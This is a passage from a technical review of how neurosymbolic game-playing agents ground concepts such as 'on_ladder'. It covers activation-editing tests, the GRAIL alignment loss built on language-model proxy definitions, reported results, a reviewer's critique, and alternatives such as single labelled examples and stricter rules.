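| Layer edited | Player's route: probe | Player's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
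| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The probes' directions worked much better than random ones, particularly for the player's route. But random directions succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied so much that a test with only one could have given almost any baseline. Some random directions probably made the short route unattractive just by disturbing its squares. Adding the direction for a *wrong* value, such as "up" where the long route goes down, would have been another useful control.

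Bush and colleagues also read the agent's plan after the edits. In their examples, the long route now appeared even in squares they had not edited. The agent had apparently worked the edit into a new plan, which is stronger evidence than a changed action alone.

These concepts describe what the agent will do, whereas `on_ladder` describes the scene. Editing "the box will go left" gives the agent a new plan that it can carry out. Adding an `on_ladder` direction while the player is standing on an open platform would give the agent a false description of the scene. An agent that acts on the concept would try to climb and fail, so the tester should measure the probability of pressing "up" rather than the player's final position.

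### Meaning and influence are separate

Setting a concept's value bypasses whatever normally computes it, so the test shows what the agent does with the concept but not whether the concept holds for the right objects. An `on_ladder` concept that holds for the wrong ladder would pass, because raising its value still makes the player climb. Labels and altered scenes test the concept's meaning but don't show whether the agent uses it.

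| | The agent acts on it | The agent hardly acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| **It matches a human concept** | The direction of the next push in Sokoban | "Six divers are on board" in Seaquest |
| **It matches no known human concept** | C16 in Go | The groups that PRISM found in Breakout |

The Seaquest predicate is fully grounded because the program counts the divers. It would pass every test of meaning in the previous sections, but its weight of 0.02 gives it almost no influence. This combination is the most likely to mislead a reader of the rules, because the rules are worded accurately.

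C16 is the reverse case, with a large influence and no known meaning, though someone may yet find a description that fits it. `close_by_monkey`, which has the highest weight of any blending rule in Kangaroo, is a more awkward case because its name doesn't quite fit. The rule also holds for monkeys one floor up.

In Breakout, the correct move depends on where the ball is heading. Pravetz explains that the clustering grouped frames that looked alike but needed opposite moves. The policy therefore learned how often each move occurs overall, almost regardless of the group. Its reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the same as for random play. The conclusion that the policy ignored the groups is inferred from its training error, because Pravetz doesn't report a test of replacing the groups in Breakout, although he did so in Go.

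Most real concepts fall between these extremes. A predicate may fit its name on one floor but not on another, or affect the action only when no enemy is near. A tester should therefore report whether the predicate fits its name and whether it affects the action in the situations that matter.

### Values the agent has never met

An edit can give the policy a combination of concept values that never occurs in training. For example, Range might indicate that an opponent is close enough to tag while Position puts that opponent on the far side of the field. The policy's response to that combination reveals little about how it normally uses Range. Correcting only some of the concepts can create such contradictions, which may be another reason these partial corrections sometimes lowered the win rate.

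Explicit rules are less vulnerable because their arithmetic is the same for every combination of truth values. The policies in PRISM avoid the problem because each replacement was the number of a real group, and the policy had no other input that could conflict with it.

The size of an edit to a hidden layer also matters, because adding a direction at ten times its usual strength may produce activations unlike any in training. One remedy is to take values from real play. For `on_ladder`, a tester could find two frames that differ in little except whether the player is on a ladder, measure both along the probe's direction, and move one frame's activations only as far as the other's value. Increasing the edit in small steps also helps. If climbing becomes steadily more likely, the agent probably uses the direction normally, whereas a sudden jump at an extreme value is more likely to be an artefact.

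The direction may also encode more than one concept. If raising `on_ladder` also changes the output of a probe for "a monkey is nearby", the tester can't tell which concept changed the action.

### Other parts that make up for the edit

If a tester sets `on_ladder` to 0 and the player climbs anyway, the agent may not be using the concept, or it may be getting the same information elsewhere. In the Kangaroo agents, the neural half still receives the pixels that show the player on the ladder. In the soft tag players, the residual layer could supply the information the tester removed. Zabounidis and colleagues often only partly decorrelated this layer from the concepts, because doing so thoroughly made training unstable. Even with no correlation left, the layer could contain the same information in a more complicated form.

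A network can also undo the tester's changes. The Sokoban agent updates its internal numbers three times per move, and Bush and colleagues repeated the edits to the short route at every step. After a single edit, the agent might have detected the short route again.

Raising a concept and lowering it therefore test different things. If raising `on_ladder` where it is normally low makes the player climb, the concept can cause climbing. If lowering it where it is normally high stops the player from climbing, nothing else in the agent was enough to replace it. When lowering it has no effect, the tester can check whether the concept reappears in later layers, then lower it everywhere it appears at once. In an agent like Rößler's, this also means setting β to 0, so that only the rules control the player. If the player then stops climbing, the rules use the concept, and the neural half had kept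 the player climbing in the full game.

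## Tying a concept to its intended meaning during training

The tests described so far can find a misaligned concept only after an agent has learned it. Researchers can also try to prevent misalignment by giving the agent information that reward doesn't provide, such as a definition, a labelled example or a stricter rule. For `on_ladder` in Kangaroo, this information mainly has to specify which of the three ladders counts. It should also leave the agent some freedom to learn the concept's exact boundary, which depends on details of the game that the person writing the definition may not know.

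### Definitions from a language model

In the GRAIL paper, Shindo and colleagues had a language model define each predicate in Python. They call each definition a proxy function because it stands in for the best valuation function, which nobody knows. They generated one set of proxies with Claude 4 Sonnet and another with GPT-4o.

Rößler prints the prompt, which is the same for every predicate except for a few blanks. For `left_of_ladder`, he asked the model for a function that calculates whether the player is left of a ladder and can reach it by going right. He also gave the model the sizes of the screen and the objects, and two rules of the game: the player can walk and jump only on a platform, and climbs ladders to reach the platform above.

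These definitions are therefore less generic than the GRAIL paper suggests. The prompt states what the player should be able to do when the predicate holds, which makes a purely horizontal reading of "left of" less plausible. But it doesn't give the platforms' positions, so the models had to set the allowed vertical offset without them. This may be why both models identified the right ladder but got the extent wrong.

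Rößler also asked for a probability expressing the model's certainty. A proxy value of 0.6 may therefore reflect the model's uncertainty about the game, but the agent uses it as a degree of truth.

He considered two other sources of definitions. People could correct the concepts during training, which would be accurate but take a lot of their time. Ready-made functions for basic concepts such as "left" would need almost no work, but might be too imprecise to help.

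### The alignment loss

At each training step, the algorithm evaluates the learned function and its proxy at every point of the 49 by 49 grid used for heatmaps. The alignment loss is the average cross-entropy between them, the measure from the section on heatmaps,

L_align = (1/|P|) · Σₚ (1/K²) · Σ −[g · log v + (1 − g) · log(1 − v)],

where P is the set of predicates, K is 49, and the inner sum runs over all grid points. At each point, g is the proxy's value and v is the learned one.

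The earlier example with three ladders shows how this resolves the ambiguity. The player is on ladder 3, and an untrained network returns 0.52 for ladder 1, 0.50 for ladder 2 and 0.49 for ladder 3. If climbing leads to reward, the reward mostly raises the value for ladder 1, because that value is already the highest. The alignment loss acts on each value separately, and its gradient with respect to the network's raw output is v − g. A good proxy for `on_ladder` is 1 at ladder 3's offset and 0 at the other two, so the gradients are 0.52, 0.50 and −0.51. Training therefore lowers the first two values and raises the third. Once ladder 3's value is the highest by a few hundredths, nearly all the credit from reward goes to it as well.

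As with heatmap scores, concepts that cover a small area have little effect on the loss. Raising the learned value from 0.01 to 0.99 wherever the proxy is 1 improves a predicate's average loss by 0.023 if it is `on_ladder` and covers 12 grid points, but by 0.115 if it is `left_of_ladder` and covers a band of 60. `on_ladder` therefore gets less guidance, although picking out the wrong ladder does at least as much damage for `on_ladder` as for `left_of_ladder`.

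Shindo and colleagues mention ranking losses as an alternative but haven't tested them. These losses would preserve only the order of the proxy's values. For example, one could require `on_ladder` to be higher at ladder 3's offset than at the other two, which is all the agent needs to choose the right ladder.

The complete training objective is

L = L_RL + (1 − f · t/T) · λ · L_align,

where λ is the weight of the alignment loss, t is the current training step and T is the total number of steps. (The GRAIL paper writes c_CA for λ and γ_CA for f.) The fading factor f is between 0 and 1. With f = 0, the weight stays at λ throughout, and with f = 1 it falls steadily to zero. If λ is 0.3 and f is 1, for example, the weight is 0.15 halfway through training.

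L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, which also slightly favours policies that keep trying different actions. The algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, limits how much the policy can change in each round of training. For these agents, once an action's probability has risen by 10 percent within a round, the loss gives no incentive to raise it further.

### Results in the simplified games

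The table shows the returns that Shindo and colleagues report for the games without enemies, where only the rules control the player. In Skiing, a less negative return is better.

| Source of the concepts | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's proxies, fixed | 1112 ± 40 | 783 ± 63 | −5171 ± 124 |
| Claude's proxies, fixed | 910 ± 63 | 559 ± 46 | −5388 ± 60 |
| Reward alone | 1280 ± 372 | 953 ± 14 | −5086 ± 128 |
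| Reward and ChatGPT's proxies | 3540 ± 131 | 874 ± 40 | −5253 ± 95 |
| Reward and Claude's proxies | 3625 ± 36 | 981 ± 162 | −5021 ± 22 |
| Hand-written | 3683 ± 29 | 983 ± 93 | not given |

In Kangaroo, combining the proxies with reward nearly matched the hand-written concepts, though neither worked well alone. Agents trained with both reached the joey twice per episode, as did the agent with hand-written concepts, compared with 0.63 times for ChatGPT's fixed proxies and 0.51 for Claude's. Plausibly, the proxies determined which ladder counts and reward then corrected the boundary.

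The other two games, Seaquest and Skiing, give much less support for the method. Agents guided by Claude's proxies did about as well as agents trained on reward alone, and those guided by ChatGPT's proxies did somewhat worse. The alignment loss may still have brought the concepts closer to their intended meaning in Skiing, since return doesn't measure that. But Shindo and colleagues show no Skiing heatmaps for agents trained on reward alone, so readers can't compare the two.

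The results for fixed proxies in Seaquest are also uncertain. The GRAIL paper reports 13.15 rescues per episode with Claude's proxies, but Rößler reports 2.46. If the rule weights were fixed too, nothing was trained, so chance differences between training runs can't explain the gap. The two publications probably differ in their definitions, rules or test settings.

### How much weight the proxies should get

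Rößler compared several weights in Kangaroo, using Claude's proxies and no fading, and found that 0.3 worked best. With weights of 0.1 or less, `on_ladder` or `left_of_ladder` became true for the wrong ladder. With a weight of 1.0, the agent copied Claude's definitions, including their mistakes.

When Rößler repeated the runs and let the weight fade, the boundaries became sharper, and at a weight of 1.0 the agent no longer copied the definitions. At 0.3, agents learned a good policy with or without fading, but much sooner with it. He therefore recommends starting with a high weight and letting it fade.

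Fading may work because the alignment loss is strongest early in training. A starting weight of 0.3 fades below 0.1 after two thirds of training. A constant weight of 0.1 led to wrong ladders, but the faded run kept the right ones, presumably because the right ladder was by then far enough ahead for reward alone to maintain it. Switching the alignment loss off after the first tenth of training would test this more directly.

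Fading out the alignment loss is less suitable when an unintended meaning earns more reward than the intended one. Rößler trained `close_by_monkey` with an alignment loss, but the concept still came to include monkeys one floor up. As the loss's weight fell, it did less to discourage this wider meaning, which let the agent keep punching monkeys. A constant weight would have continued to discourage the wider meaning, but it would also have preserved any mistakes in the proxy.

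Someone who applies the method to a new game also has to choose a weight. The best values were 0.3 in Kangaroo, 0.1 in Skiing, and 0.3 or 0.1 in Seaquest, depending on the language model. In Kangaroo, return helps with this choice because getting the ladders wrong lowers it. When a right and a wrong meaning earn the same return, a person has to inspect the concepts instead.

### Why moving away from the proxy can help

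During training in Kangaroo, the agents reached the joey more often as their concepts moved away from Claude's proxies. Shindo and colleagues conclude that an agent has to go beyond the proxies to find concepts that work.

That must be right for these proxies, since an agent that used them unchanged had a return of only 910. But the training curves add little to this evidence. Performance usually improves during training, and the concepts become freer to move as the weight fades, so performance and concept movement could increase together even if neither caused the other.

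The finding also depends on how good the proxies are. ChatGPT's proxy definitions for Seaquest almost matched the hand-written ones, and Rößler describes the concepts learned from them as virtually identical to the proxies. These proxies needed little correction, so there was little reason for the learned concepts to differ from them.

A greater distance from the proxy does not mean a better concept either. In the small grid from the section on heatmaps, `left_of_ladder` should hold at two of 15 points. Suppose the proxy is 1 only at the point nearer the ladder and misses the other. One agent corrects this error and learns 0.9 at both points and 0.1 elsewhere. Another learns 0.1 everywhere, so its predicate never holds. Each agent disagrees strongly with the proxy at exactly one point, and both have an alignment loss of 0.25.

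### The reviewer's objection

The anonymous reviewer who called the result calibration rather than autonomous grounding explains why in the *Review of “GRAIL”* for Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence. The reviewer accepts that the agents learn from playing when a predicate applies, but argues that the list of predicates, the rules and the alignment loss largely fix the predicate's identity beforehand. For example, the rule for `left_of_ladder` makes the player go right whatever the predicate comes to mean, and the predicate's proxy is a definition written for that name.

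The runs without an alignment loss remove only one of these three influences, so they show how much the loss contributes but not how much the predicates and rules do.

The reviewer also asks how this relates to Harnad's symbol grounding problem, since the definitions come from another system that works with symbols. The reviewer says the agent takes meanings that a language model already has and adapts them to a game. The reviewer finds this reasonable and rates the work good overall, but recommends a major revision so that the claims match the evidence.

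The reviewer's proposed control, shuffling the proxies among the predicates or corrupting some of them, could start with a simple swap between `left_of_ladder` and `right_of_ladder`, with the rules unchanged. The alignment loss would then pull `left_of_ladder` towards positions to the right of the ladder, where its rule sends the player the wrong way. There are at least three possible results:

- `left_of_ladder` still ends up to the left of the right ladder, and the return recovers. The rules and reward would then be enough to fix its identity.
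- It stays on the right, and the return collapses. In that case, the proxy would have decided.
- The player reaches the joey, but the predicate holds for a ladder on another floor. The agent would then have satisfied the rule and the reward without learning the intended concept.

Researchers would learn nothing from changing only the names, because the agent never reads them. Once the language model has written the definitions, training would proceed in exactly the same way if the predicate `left_of_ladder` were called `p1`.

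In Seaquest, agents trained on reward alone mostly learned the right directions, which is some evidence that the rules and reward can determine a predicate's identity without any proxy. The large drop in performance without the alignment loss, which the reviewer cites as evidence that the proxies matter for identity, occurred only in Kangaroo. The broader objection still holds, because even in Seaquest the agents depended on rules they didn't learn.

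Shindo and colleagues had conceded part of this in their submitted manuscript. They write that the predicates, the rules and the lists of objects all come from outside the system, although they keep the word "autonomous" in the title. They also acknowledge that a fundamentally wrong proxy could mislead the agent early in training, and that nobody has systematically studied corrupted proxies or different prompts. In their experiments, they used one prompt template per game and took the first valid code the language model returned.

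### Testing against the training signal

If a proxy was used to train a concept, agreement with that proxy is not independent evidence that the concept is right. Close agreement shows that training with the alignment loss worked. If the proxy has the wrong boundary, an agent that matches it perfectly has learned the same wrong boundary.

The predicate for thrown coconuts in Kangaroo, which never applied in play, matched the proxies closely only because of the alignment loss.

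Using a different language model for the test helps only partly. Researchers could train an agent with Claude's proxies and compare its concepts with ChatGPT's, but both models wrote their definitions from the same prompt. If that prompt leaves out the positions of the platforms, both may make similar mistakes. If the language model that wrote the proxies also labels individual scenes, its labels may rest on the same misunderstanding.

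The hand-written functions are a better reference because they played no part in training these agents. Scenes with moved ladders and labels from people who haven't seen the proxies are also better references. But a reference loses some of its independence when researchers use it to choose a setting. If someone picks the weight whose heatmaps look most like the hand-written ones, that choice partly explains the resemblance. A fair test then needs predicates, scenes or a game that didn't influence the choice.

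### One labelled example per concept

An agent may not need a complete definition of a concept. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) used as few as one labelled example per concept to prevent reasoning shortcuts, though they trained their models on correct answers rather than reward.

Their method uses prototypes. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, which gives it a position in an abstract space. The average position of the labelled examples of a concept is that concept's prototype. For a new image, the probability of each concept depends on the image's squared distance d² from the prototype:

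probability of a concept = exp(−d²) / (sum of exp(−d²) over all competing concepts).

If the squared distances from three prototypes are 1, 2 and 5, for example, the probabilities are 72, 27 and 1 percent.

When the model gets an answer wrong, the correction is largest for the concepts the image already resembles. In a worked example with a picture of a dog, Andolfi and Giunchiglia calculate error signals of about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat", 0.25 for "duck" and 0.0005 for "shark". In an ordinary network, all four are about 1.0, so the correction doesn't favour the right animal.

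In Kangaroo, too, the leading candidate gets most of the credit, but which candidate leads at the start of training is arbitrary. A labelled example makes the right candidate likely to lead.

DeepProbLog is an established system that combines neural networks with logical rules. With one labelled example per concept, the average F1 of its concepts rose from 4 to 96 percent on a task with sums of handwritten digits, and from 25 to 94 percent on one with patterns of coloured shapes.

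The method can work without examples of some concepts. If at least two of the competing concepts have a label, it places the prototypes of the concepts without examples near the average of the known ones. The theoretical analysis of how many shortcuts remain assumes that the images of each concept form a separate cluster.

A similar approach might work for `on_ladder`. Labeling a single state to show that the player is on ladder 3 and not on ladder 1 or 2 would resolve the ambiguity in the earlier example. `left_of_ladder` would probably need more examples, because it covers a long band rather than a cluster around one point. Andolfi and Giunchiglia didn't test spatial predicates like these.

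### Stricter rules

Rules can also make unintended meanings harder to learn. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) addresses two kinds of shortcuts, again in models that learn from correct answers.

In the first kind, a model satisfies a rule without using it. Suppose a network has no labelled pictures of the digit 6, but must follow the rule that a picture is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. It can satisfy this rule by never recognising a 9 in an upside-down picture, but then it never learns what a 6 looks like. In the second kind, the model confuses concepts, such as reading a 2 as a 3 and a 3 as a 2 when only their sum matters.

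Takemura and Inoue write all the rules into a matrix where each column represents a specific statement or its negation, such as "the first picture is a 2 and the second is a 3". When the network breaks a rule, the error goes directly to the statements involved. They report that this significantly reduces both kinds of shortcuts compared with earlier methods based on soft probabilities.

But the rules in their addition example also contain more information than ordinary addition. For a sum of 5, the printed rule requires the first picture to be a 2 and the second a 3, while addition would also allow a 3 followed by a 2. The rule therefore practically labels both pictures, and this alone excludes the confused reading. Unless the other methods received equally specific rules, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the matrix.

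The matrix method also uses a different "or", which adds the values and caps the sum at 1. If the three ladders have values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, they all receive the same push, so the ladder with the highest value gains no advantage. But the equal push doesn't identify the right ladder either. Once the values add up to more than 1, as with 0.52, 0.50 and 0.49, none of them receives a push, and the agent can't learn from that state.

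In Kangaroo, a simpler change is to add a same-floor condition to the rules. Each movement rule printed in Shindo and colleagues' journal manuscript includes one, `same_level_ladder`, which is like the condition in BlendRL's rule. If this condition is a fixed, correct function, it is 0 for every ladder on another floor. Multiplying by 0 removes those ladders from the rule, so reward can no longer teach the agent to use them.

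Rößler's rules don't include this condition, although the two publications report the same returns for the agents with an alignment loss. If the rules had included a correct `same_level_ladder`, the poor results of agents trained on reward alone in Kangaroo would be hard to explain. The published results therefore probably come from rules without the condition, or from a version in which the agents had to learn it too. Comparing agents with and without a fixed `same_level_ladder` would show whether one extra condition can replace the alignment loss in this game.

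### Labelled episodes and varied scenes

Few of these alternatives have been tried on agents that learn from reward. One of the few is *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), a framework in which people give agents tasks in a formal language. It learns propositions, which are true-or-false statements about the scene, from about 350 labeled trajectories (recorded episodes), then uses them to define tasks for the agent.

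Learning the concepts from labels first keeps reward from changing them, as does freezing the concept layer in LICORICE. But an agent may find situations in which a proposition is wrongly classified as true. If the reward depends on that proposition, the agent can earn the reward without completing the task. The labelled episodes therefore need to include situations that a better agent will reach later.

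More varied scenes could help without any definitions or labels. Suppose each ladder in Kangaroo had ten possible horizontal positions, chosen independently at the start of every episode. A player on the lowest ladder would be directly below the top ladder in only about one episode in ten. An agent that had learned "on the ladder two floors above" would fail to climb in the other nine, and the lost reward would train it away from that meaning.

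The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Agents trained on reward alone learned better concepts in Seaquest than in Kangaroo. Seaquest has more varied scenes, but the games also differ in other ways. In Pong, an agent trained against the lazy enemy played the altered game well, but the researchers measured only its score, not its concepts.

Varying the scenes also can't correct an unintended meaning that earns more reward wherever the objects are. Even if monkeys appeared in different places, an agent could still do well by treating a monkey one floor up as close, as long as waiting to punch it earned more reward than climbing.
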